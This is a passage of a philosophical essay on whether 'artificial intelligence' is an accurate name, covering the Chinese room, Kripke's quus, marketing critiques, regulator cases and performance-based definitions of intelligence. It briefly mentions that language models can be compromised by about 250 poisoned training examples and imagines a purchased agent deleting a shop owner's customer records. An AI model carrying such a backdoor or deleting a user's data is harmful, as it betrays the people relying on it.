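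Bérard has more support from medieval authors who did separate the powers. Liber locorum communium's *An intelligence irreducible to artificiality* (2025) paraphrases a 2025 article by the scholar Laure Soignac, who finds that Cistercian and Franciscan writers could imagine something like rationality in animals but nothing like intelligence. She thinks Europeans began to lose this distinction around 1300, and that the loss eventually made the idea of an artificial intelligence possible. She also thinks the notion of reason became poorer in the process, and she partly blames Albert the Great for treating the logic of the schools as if it were the natural working of the mind.

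The name "artificial reason" therefore suits someone who agrees with Hobbes that reasoning is reckoning, and with the older tradition that understanding is a higher power. This position is coherent, though neither Hobbes nor Aquinas held it.

### Whether "intelligence" has to mean understanding

The claim that intelligence is understanding can seem to rest on what a Latin word once meant, but a word's origin doesn't settle its current meaning. English "nice", for example, comes from *nescius*, which means "ignorant". Reyes Cárdenas (2023), in *What kind of “intelligence” is Artificial Intelligence?*, goes back to the Latin roots and to Aquinas, and argues that intelligence is a mode of being as well as a set of functions. He complains that psychologists who define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new situations have assumed their answer from the start. The complaint is fair, but it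 also applies to anyone who starts with Aquinas's definition.

An essay for Georgetown University's Berkley Center points out that Chinese distinguishes *zhineng*, intelligence as capability, from *zhihui*, wisdom. The usual Chinese name for AI, *rengong zhineng*, uses the word for capability. A Chinese speaker who fully agreed with the Vatican's note about machines could probably still use that name comfortably. The comparison is loose, because *zhihui* is not an exact equivalent of *intellectus*, but it suggests that the complaint about the name is partly about English and related European languages, which use one word for both ideas.

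The critics' history also omits that "intelligence" was used in the narrower sense of problem-solving well before there were computers. Binet and Simon were already judging children's intelligence by their success at graded tasks in 1905, yet Oxford University Press's essayist, following the writer Erik Larson, holds Alan Turing partly responsible for reducing intelligence to problem-solving.

A better defence of the claim relies on how people judge intelligence rather than on Latin. Suppose a student gets full marks in a difficult physics exam, and her teacher then learns that she got the answers beforehand and memorized them. He will stop treating the marks as a sign of intelligence, although the answers are the same. People evidently care about how someone reached an answer as well as whether it is right.

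McCarthy himself saw this. In their preface to *Automata Studies*, he and Shannon imagined a machine with a stored reply to everything anyone could say to it. The machine would pass Turing's test, because people could not tell its conversation from a human's, but they thought it would not fit the ordinary idea of thinking. They suggested that a better definition of thinking would have to take account of how the machine arrives at its replies, and mentioned the difference between solving a problem and having memorized the answer. The philosopher Ned Block developed the same example in 1981.

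The example of a student who memorizes physics answers shows that correct output is not enough for intelligence in one ordinary sense of the word. It doesn't show that intelligence also requires a direct grasp of principles. A program that worked out the answers by a general method, and could apply that method to new problems, would differ from the student. People also call dogs and crows intelligent without thinking they understand why a whole is greater than its part. So "intelligence" means understanding in one current sense of the word, and the name "artificial intelligence" misleads only people who hear it in that sense.

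### The Chinese room

The claim that carrying out steps is not understanding needs an argument, because defining understanding as whatever machines lack shows nothing about machines. The best-known argument is in the American philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale on programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer that he did not, though this is not stated in the story. Some researchers held that a program that could answer such questions literally understood the story.

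Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to pass out in response to those passed in. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and his replies are so good that they take him for a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. If someone passes him a question in English, he answers that too, but he knows what it means. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since he could run any program without it.

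Many people objected that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and the paper on which he makes notes. According to this "systems reply", the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not, just as a brain can understand a story that none of its nerve cells understands.

Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know that a certain symbol meant "hamburger". Defenders of the systems reply said that by memorizing the rules he would have created a second system within himself, with its own answers to questions, and that he could not find out what it understood by asking what *he* understood. Searle thought the only reason to credit this second system with understanding was its good replies, and whether good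 replies are enough was the point in dispute.

Searle is right about that, but the man's failure to understand Chinese shows only that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about. To conclude that there is no understanding at all, one has to assume that the man would be aware of any understanding his activity produced. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also complained that the story leads readers to picture a man with a few slips of paper. The amount of calculation in a real system supports his complaint. A model the size of GPT-3 performs about two operations for each of its 175 billion parameters to produce one fragment of text. A man who did one operation a second and never slept would need roughly 11,000 years per fragment. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a system would be like from the inside. However, the amount of calculation does not explain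 how understanding would arise, and Searle could fairly ask what the extra years of arithmetic would add.

Searle thought that understanding was part of the physical world. He held that brains produce it by their biology, much as stomachs produce digestion, and that people are themselves a kind of machine that can think. He concluded that a computer simulating a brain need not understand anything, just as a computer simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But some simulations do produce the real thing. People can do real sums on a simulated pocket calculator, so the strength of Searle's comparison depends largely on whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

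### Whether a calculator adds

The American philosopher James Ross would have rejected the arithmetic example. He argued in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) that no machine really adds, because no physical process can determine which function it is computing.

He drew on a puzzle that Saul Kripke had published ten years earlier. Kripke defined an operation called "quus". When both numbers are below 57, *x* quus *y* is the same as *x* + *y*, and otherwise it is 5. If a machine has only ever dealt with numbers below 57, its answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. Testing it with 57 would rule out this version of quus, but another version departs from addition at 58, and another at a number too large for the machine to handle before it wears out. Any machine gives only finitely many answers, and infinitely many functions agree with all of them.

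Ross held that a machine's circuits alone do not settle which function it computes. He meant that there is no fact to discover, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can discover it. For example, a calculator with eight digits shows an error message when a sum comes to 100 million. Either it adds and has run out of room, or it computes a different function that has "error" as its correct value there. Engineers call it an adding machine with a limit because that is what they set out to build, but this explanation relies on their intentions.

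Ross argued that human thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process is. When a person adds, she performs an operation that covers every pair of numbers, including those she will never encounter. Her reasoning is just as general when she infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*." If people only did something that resembled these operations in the cases tried so far, no one would ever have made a valid inference, and anyone who argued for that conclusion would be relying on the ability they denied. Ross concluded that thinking cannot be wholly physical.

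Ross's argument, if sound, would support a stronger claim than most of the critics make. Bérard thinks that machines calculate without understanding, but on Ross's view they do not even calculate, except in the sense that people can use them to calculate. Edward Feser, a philosopher who also argues that current AI is not intelligent, has defended Ross's argument at length.

The most serious difficulty is that Kripke's puzzle was about people. He imagined a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone has always meant plus by "+", and who finds nothing in her past answers, dispositions or mental images that rules out her having meant quus. If these facts do not fix what she means, it is unclear how an immaterial mind would help, since it too has considered only finitely many sums. Ross could answer that we know we add, so something must fix what we mean, but knowing that we add does not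 show what that something is. A materialist can be equally certain that she adds, and think that her brain's structure and history account for it.

Materialists also suggest that a brain process might get its function the way a heart does. A heart is for pumping blood, even when it fails, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, a brain process might count as adding because natural selection and schooling shaped it to add. It would then have a correct answer even for sums it gets wrong. It is doubtful that such a history could distinguish addition from every version of quus, since no ancestor or teacher ever dealt with the enormous numbers for which the two give different answers. Ross has found a real problem about what fixes the meaning of a thought, but it is less clear that immateriality solves it, so the argument gives only modest support to the claim that machines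 cannot understand.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who had trained as a computer scientist, drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) without appealing to angels or immaterial minds. He used Hobbes's word "reckoning" for what computers do, and thought they already did it extremely well. He contrasted this with judgment, a kind of careful thinking that must fit the world and for which the thinker takes responsibility.

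Suppose a navigation program's map shows a bridge that a flood has washed away. The driver sees the gap, concludes that the map is wrong and stops. A program with a camera might also detect the gap, update the map and stop the car, but Smith would not count this as judgment. The driver knows that there is a river beyond any map or camera image of it, and she cares whether she has got it right. The program replaces one set of data with another, and the difference between a true map and a false one matters only to the people who use it. Smith took up the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn".

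Schindler said much the same when he connected intelligence with caring about the truth, and Vervaeke listed caring among what a rational machine would need. The three reached this idea from very different starting points. Smith's version also has an advantage over the Chinese room, because he says that an understanding being holds its own representations to account and a mere calculator does not. Its weakness is that he gives no test for caring. If a machine checks its work against the world and corrects it, someone who shares his view can always say that it is only reckoning about its errors. If no behaviour could count as evidence of judgment, his distinction would be as hard to apply as the medieval one.

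Smith thought that neither the older logical programs nor the newer statistical ones were on the way to acquiring judgment, though he did not claim that machines could never acquire it.

### Whether the argument needs an immaterial mind

Critics who follow Aquinas usually connect understanding with freedom from matter. Public Discourse's essayist, for example, takes the presence of universal natures in the mind as a sign that the mind is free from material constraint. The argument is that any lump of matter is one individual thing, while a thought about what it is to be a horse applies to every horse, so the thought cannot be a state of matter. Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, has called this kind of inference the "content fallacy", because it treats a feature of what a thought is about as a feature of the thought itself. The printed word "horse" applies to every horse even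 though it is a particular patch of ink. A defender of Aquinas can answer that ink has a meaning only because readers give it one, whereas a thought needs no reader. The dispute is then about what gives thoughts their meaning, as it was after Ross's argument.

One can object to the name without taking a side on any of this. Searle thought understanding was biological, and Smith thought it depended on a certain relation to the world. Either view supports the claim that a program which only manipulates symbols is not intelligent in the older sense. Whether the mind is immaterial becomes important when a critic says that no machine will *ever* be intelligent, as Oxford University Press's essayist does. Searle's argument cannot establish that, because it applies to programs, and he allowed that people might one day build a machine with the same causal powers as a brain.

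This affects what the name gets wrong. If Ross is right that thought is immaterial, building a physical device cannot achieve the goal McCarthy was naming, and "artificial intelligence" in the sense of artificial understanding names something impossible. If Searle or Smith is right, the name may describe the goal reasonably well but the products poorly.

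## The view that the name sells the technology and lumps unlike systems together

Other critics leave aside whether machines understand anything and object that the name "artificial intelligence" groups unlike systems together, and that companies use it because it sells. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took this view in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which the podcast Voices of VR quotes: "To put it bluntly, 'AI' is a marketing term." They think people use the phrase when they will profit from making others believe that a technology is like a human.

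People who hold this view make several claims, and each needs its own evidence. They say that the name covers unrelated technologies, that sellers gain from its double meaning, that the name makes any product sound advanced, and that the word "intelligence" has been used to rank people.

### One name for many systems

In her encyclopedia article, Bender adds several systems to the programs for proteins, speech and Go, including ones that recommend products, match photographs of the same person, generate pictures, or supposedly tell from a face whether someone is a criminal. She thinks putting all of these under one name is part of the sales pitch, because people who believe a single technology folds proteins, plays chess and translates will conclude that it can learn almost anything. But she argues that these are separate systems, "all purpose-built", even if some have similar components.

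Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* repeats a comparison from *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They imagine a language whose only noun for means of transport is "vehicle", so its speakers have to use it for bicycles, container ships and nuclear submarines. Almost anything these speakers said about what vehicles can do would be true of only a few kinds.

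The armed forces provide many real examples. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, surveyed systems that people call "military AI" and asked what could go wrong with each. Five of them show the range:

| System | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Matches faces against a collection that the company puts at 10 billion images | It may identify the wrong person, perhaps more often in some ethnic groups |
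| Primer | Finds Russian speech in audio recordings, translates it and summarizes it | It may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious |
| Lavender (Israel) | Scores people on their phone use, social media connections and changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets | Officers may leave the decision about whom to kill to a program |
| PANDA (US Air Force) | Predicts when equipment will need maintenance | Its data may omit the worst failures, because wrecked aircraft often leave no records |
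| GAMECHANGER (US Department of Defense) | Searches the department's policies | A program that paraphrased a rule could change a legally important term |

The risk that Lavender may lead soldiers to kill the wrong person is not a reason to oppose a maintenance program. Wood and colleagues therefore want writers on policy to specify the kind of system they mean, what it can do, where people use it in their work and how they control it. They accept that laws and treaties may need an umbrella term to set their scope.

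Defenders of the name can also argue that broad names are useful. "Medicine" covers setting a broken leg, vaccinating a child and treating depression, which have no method in common, yet no one wants to abolish the word. Universities need it for their faculties, and governments need it for their budgets. People know enough about medicine not to assume that dentists can transplant a heart because surgeons can, but many do not know enough about AI to avoid similar mistakes.

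"AI" is also vaguer than "medicine". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, distinguish whether the things under a name have a common nature from whether speakers use the name for the same things. Medicine has no single nature, but people who talk about it mostly mean the same activities. One speaker may use "AI" for a mathematical technique, while another uses it for a chatbot or a future machine. Posters at protests against AI show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Specialists do not agree on a definition either. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, surveyed current definitions and found little cohesion, which they attribute more to philosophical assumptions than to disagreement about evidence.

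Bender's list is also out of date in one respect. Ten years ago, a company that wanted to translate documents, transcribe meetings and caption photographs needed a separate program for each, trained on its own examples. A single large model that was not built specifically for translation can now do all three, and write computer code as well. For these tasks, the impression that one system does them all is now correct, and "purpose-built" is no longer accurate.

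This reply covers tasks that consist mostly of handling language, pictures or sound. It does not cover AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, or a video site's recommendation system. AlphaFold calculates where a protein's atoms lie from its sequence of amino acids, having learned from structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. The recommendation system learns from records of what people watched. Some firms have begun to build recommenders partly out of language models, so the reply may come to cover some of those systems too. A chatbot can run AlphaFold for someone who asks about a protein, but the prediction and any errors in it still come from AlphaFold.

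Wood and colleagues' survey itself suggests that some groupings are informative. They find the same weaknesses in Ask Sage, which US government employees use for office work, and in iFinder, which the German armed forces use to search and summarize documents. Both rely on language models, which can make things up and which an attacker may be able to compromise with as few as 250 poisoned examples in the training data. Knowing that a product contains a large language model is therefore a much better guide to what to check than knowing that it contains "AI".

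### Words with two meanings

Most words have several related meanings, and listeners usually pick the right one easily. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls this innocent polysemy. It contrasts this with strategic polysemy, in which a word has both a narrow technical sense and a broad human one, and someone gains when the two are confused.

"Agent" is one of their examples. In everyday speech and in philosophy, an agent has goals, considers what to do and is often responsible for the result. In computer science, an agent can be any program that turns inputs into outputs. Google describes its agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory" and as having some autonomy to make decisions.

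A shop owner who reads that description may imagine something like a junior employee. If she buys an agent and it deletes her customer records, the seller can answer her complaint by saying that the agent is only software and that supervising it was her job. The seller would then be using the technical sense of the word to avoid blame, after its everyday sense helped make the sale.

LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", and also find it in the use of "hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment". They do not claim that everyone who uses these words means to deceive. A researcher may use "agent" in good faith and a journalist may repeat it, but the confusion can still help a company raise money.

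If nobody has to intend the confusion, however, the charge applies to many technical terms. Statisticians call a result "significant" when chance alone would seldom produce one like it, and a drug company gains when patients take the word to mean "important". Few people conclude that statisticians chose a dishonest word. LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that "agent" has a legitimate technical history. Their evidence consists of definitions, advertisements and headlines, which do not show how many buyers or investors were misled. Their case is strongest against sellers who use the broad sense of a term in advertising but rely on the narrow sense when they defend their claims.

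Sellers can let buyers take "intelligence" to mean understanding, then say it means only performance when someone objects. McCarthy may have been wrong about intelligence, but it would be unfair to accuse him of this. He was open about judging intelligence by performance, and he did not change his meaning when critics challenged him.

Researchers can also mislead themselves. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds a programmer what a part of a program is for, and it is wishful when it names a mental ability that the programmer only hopes the program has. A program runs the same way whether its main loop is called UNDERSTAND or G0034.

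People take account of a system's name. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) reprints a passage in which McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

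McDermott applied the same test to programs that stored knowledge as a network of labelled points. Such a program might link HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with the label IS-A, and a reader could easily suppose it contained knowledge about happiness. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program contains only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious" (quoted in Read the Sequences, *Truly Part of You*). He also made fun of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which solved puzzles, and proposed calling it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". He ended by saying that most people in AI were responsible, but that praise was beyond the scope of the paper.

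Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found the same habit in the names of tests. One widely used set of language tasks was called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored the people they were compared with on such tests, news outlets announced that computers were better than humans at reading or understanding language. But the tests covered only limited versions of those abilities, and a program could sometimes do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

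Mitchell considered "machine learning" wishful too, because people can use what they have learned in new situations and the programs of 2021 often could not. Large language models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, so that example is weaker now. McDermott's test allows for such a change, because "until proven innocent" implies that a program could be shown to deserve its name.

### What the label is worth

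Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it describes and evaluates at the same time. Calling a man cruel, for example, both describes how he treats others and condemns it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" is a thick concept because calling any system "AI" can suggest technical sophistication and authority.

However, the evaluation that "AI" conveys has changed over the years, as a brand's reputation can, whereas "cruel" has remained a criticism. Mitchell recalls that when she received her doctorate in 1990, after the field had disappointed its funders, someone advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that college students have been booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies.

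In recent years that brand has been worth money. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to what about 40 per cent of them sold. Outside analysts had often classified the start-ups, so many of them may never have made a false claim. MMC also found that AI start-ups raised between 15 and 50 per cent more in a funding round than other software companies, though some of that difference may reflect better products.

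Cases brought by US regulators are more direct evidence, because they concern what companies told their customers and investors:

- In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, which had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments, paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.
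- In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases together. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but had not tested whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. It agreed to pay $193,000.
- In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when in fact most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's finances.
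- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, while workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did so by hand.
- In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which had sold what it called conversational AI to small businesses, over its claims about how much its customers would earn.

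These cases suggest that sellers thought the label valuable enough to lie or exaggerate about. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that "AI" refers to nothing in particular, since a regulator can prove that a company falsely claimed to use AI only if using it differs from not using it. In Saniger's case, no one needed an exact definition of AI to distinguish software from human workers.

Bender told National Geographic that what companies mean by "AI" is "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). In the slides for a talk, she attributes the spread of the term to investment rather than technical advances. Investment and technical advances are difficult to separate, because investors' money paid for larger models, which could do more.

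Even if everyone who used the name wanted money, it might still be accurate. New Zealand exporters began calling the Chinese gooseberry a "kiwifruit" in 1959 to help sell it in the United States, and the old name was the misleading one, because the fruit is not a gooseberry. But according to the sagas, Erik the Red called an icy island Greenland so that people would want to settle there. A seller's motive is a good reason to check a name, but people still have to examine the thing it names.

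### A word with a history of ranking people

Bender objects that "intelligence" has roots in race science. The philosopher Stephen Cave argued in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that people have long used the concept to justify the power of some groups over others. Aristotle thought that those who could foresee things with their minds were natural rulers. Later, European colonists claimed a right to govern peoples they considered less intelligent, and men used a similar argument to keep women out of public life.

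Intelligence tests made such claims look scientific. Binet warned against treating his test results as a fixed quantity. In the United States, the psychologist Henry Goddard used a translation of the tests to classify people as "feeble-minded", and he wanted the state to prevent them from having children. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" in the Supreme Court decision that allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, whom officials had classified as feeble-minded.

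Cave thinks this history still affects how people talk about AI. People who associate intelligence with professional work may worry most about machines replacing lawyers and doctors, even when other workers are more likely to be replaced. People who believe that the more intelligent are entitled to rule will tend to fear a machine more intelligent than themselves.

This history does not show that machines lack intelligence. The word has the same history when people apply it to a child or a crow, and few people object to that. But the history is a good reason to be wary of anyone who argues that a system should make decisions because it is more intelligent than the people it would decide for. Cave's explanation of why people fear superintelligence also does not show that the fear is unfounded. A very capable system could be dangerous because it was good at achieving its aims, whether or not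 anyone thought it had a right to rule.

### The people the name leaves out

Machine learning researcher Michael Jordan complains that the name directs attention to the wrong problems. In a 2021 interview quoted in Mind Matters' *AI Researcher*, he said people talk as if there were "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" that competes with humans. His essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018) gives an example of what they overlook.

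When Jordan's wife was pregnant, an ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist told the couple that such spots raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20, and that a test could show whether the baby had it but had a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the first figure came from a British study done about ten years earlier, with a lower-resolution scanner than the hospital's. He concluded that the spots were probably noise that the older machine would not have shown. The couple declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy. Jordan thought that many other parents must have received the same advice, and that some had lost healthy babies as a result. Asking whether computers can think would not have revealed the mistake, which was to apply statistics from one machine to images from another.

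Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues that the name hides the people whose work goes into the systems. In his *New Yorker* essay *There Is No A.I.* (2023), he described a language model as a way of combining what many people have written, and suggested thinking of it as a form of social collaboration. He would like such systems to track whose work most influenced each output, so that those people could be credited or paid. This would be hard, because training blends an enormous number of texts into a single set of parameters. His description might still be right, but it does not settle whether a system made from other people's writing can also be intelligent.

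One organization has given up the name. Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, announced that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, which she directed, would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". She thought that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". She cited research by the FrameWorks Institute, which led her to conclude that many people do not know what AI is but assume it is smarter than they are. She gave her staff four rules for what to write instead:

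- Describe the technology and how it works. Instead of writing that face recognition uses AI, they might write that companies use massive data sets to train algorithms to match images of faces.
- Point out what companies or governments are keeping secret. Instead of writing that employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions, they might write that employers use software "advertised as having the ability" to label emotions, and that its makers will not explain how it works.
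- Name the companies. Instead of writing that states use AI to check the identities of people who apply for unemployment benefits, they might write that states hire a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching program Rekognition.
- Attribute actions to people. They might write "machine training", which sounds like something a person does, instead of "machine learning".

Tucker's reasons for her rules have aged less well than the rules themselves. She wrote that there was no sign of a computer that people would reliably mistake for a human. Three years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character, participants took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

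The rules do not depend on that prediction, and they suit a system with one purpose very well. A person applying for benefits learns far more from the sentence about ID.me and Amazon than from the word "AI", including whom to complain to. The rules are less helpful for a general model. An accurate description of how it works is the same whether someone uses the model to translate a letter, teach algebra or write software, and anyone repeating that description would soon want a shorter name, such as "large language model".

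## The view that the name is accurate because intelligence is performance

People usually judge intelligence by performance. A teacher goes by a pupil's answers, an employer by a candidate's work, and biologists call crows intelligent because they have seen the birds bend wire into hooks. Defenders of the name "artificial intelligence" think people should judge machines the same way. They argue that if a program solves hard problems in many subjects, and that evidence would lead people to call a human intelligent, people should call the program intelligent too.

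The physics student who memorized her answers seems to be a counterexample, since her teacher changes his mind about her although her marks stay the same. A defender can reply that he is still judging her by performance, but over a wider range of questions than the exam contained. Her marks had led him to expect that she could solve unfamiliar problems, and now he expects her to fail the next exam. Anyone who defines intelligence by performance therefore has to say how wide the range of questions must be.

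### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought it would be absurd to answer the question from the way people normally use the words, because that would be like settling it with an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version people now call the Turing test, the judge has to tell a machine from a human.

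Typing keeps the machine's looks and voice out of the contest, and the questions can be about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, then spends thirty seconds on the sum and gets it wrong, as a person might.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this would mean that nobody could be sure anyone else thinks. People avoid this difficulty by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that oral exams, which resemble his game, are already used to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an exam for a machine that had written a sonnet about a summer's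 day. The examiner suggests a winter's day instead, and the machine objects that nobody would like the comparison. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical one. The physics teacher could have exposed his student with a few questions of this kind.

Turing did not offer his test as a definition of intelligence. He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, called the test one-sided, since an intelligent machine might fail because it doesn't know enough about people to imitate one.

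Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People still dispute whether machines think, so his date was too early. If usage does shift that far, "artificial intelligence" will become an accurate name even if the machines stay the same.

### Intelligence as success at reaching goals

McCarthy himself defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which does not involve imitation. He thought that people, many animals and some machines had it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" separates working out what to do from being able to do it. Getting a piano upstairs takes both strong arms and a plan for turning it on the landing, but only the plan would count as intelligence.

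McCarthy would not give a yes or no answer to whether a machine is intelligent. He argued that intelligence involves many mechanisms and that researchers had worked out how to make computers carry out some of them, so he was willing to call programs that used those mechanisms well "somewhat intelligent". He admitted that nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence.

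Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) condenses definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An "agent" is anything that receives signals and acts on them, such as a person, a dog or a program. The words "wide range" are meant to exclude systems that do only one thing well. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

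They then turned the statement into a formula. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's score in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where that total cannot exceed 1.

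There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They measure an environment's complexity, *K*, by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a very short program can print it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus *K*, so each extra bit halves it. An agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of the weight times the score:

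Intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a *K* of 3 and one with a *K* of 5. (Realistic environments would need much longer programs.)

| Environment | Weight | A's score | A's weighted score | B's score | B's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler (*K* = 3) | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| More complex (*K* = 5) | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.0063 | 0.9 | 0.0281 |
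| Total | | | 0.119 | | 0.091 |

Agent A scores as more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average (0.7 against 0.55), because each point B earns in the complex environment counts only a quarter as much as a point in the simple one.

Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A person taking an intelligence test may have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Legg and Hutter give a formula that fits those four numbers and continues with 58, yet everyone regards 10 as the intelligent answer because it follows the simplest pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One can doubt that simple environments matter most, since people would do better to hire B if the world they live in resembles the complex environment.

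Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not include understanding. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, whatever goes on inside them, and Legg and Hutter write that they do "not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside". Writers on the dangers of AI often use similar definitions, because a system that is good at reaching its goals can do harm without understanding anything.

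The measure is still demanding. Deep Blue would get a very low total, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every possible future, would get the highest possible total, but no computer could run it. Nobody can calculate a real system's exact total, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Researchers would have to estimate it from a sample of environments.

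Legg and Hutter report that the most common criticism they heard was that an equation obviously could not define intelligence. Their formula shows that a definition based on performance can be exact. But Legg and Hutter concede that they don't know how well a human being would score, because the human brain is specialized for the information that human senses provide. If a simple learning program outscored humans, most people would probably conclude that the formula measured something other than what they call intelligence.

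### Skill and the speed of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or providing enormous amounts of practice. He therefore defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from the old ones.

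Suppose two people end up equally good at a card game, but one needed three hands to learn it and the other needed three thousand. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learning to some extent, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime. But it deducts nothing for knowledge the agent started with. A program with a winning strategy written in by its programmer would score higher than one that had to work the strategy out.

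Chollet's definition has no term for understanding either, but it does require an examiner to know something about a system's history, because the system's answers alone do not show how much its training helped. This matters for large language models, whose training text would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read. To reduce the advantage of prior knowledge, Chollet designed coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker has to infer a new rule from a few examples.

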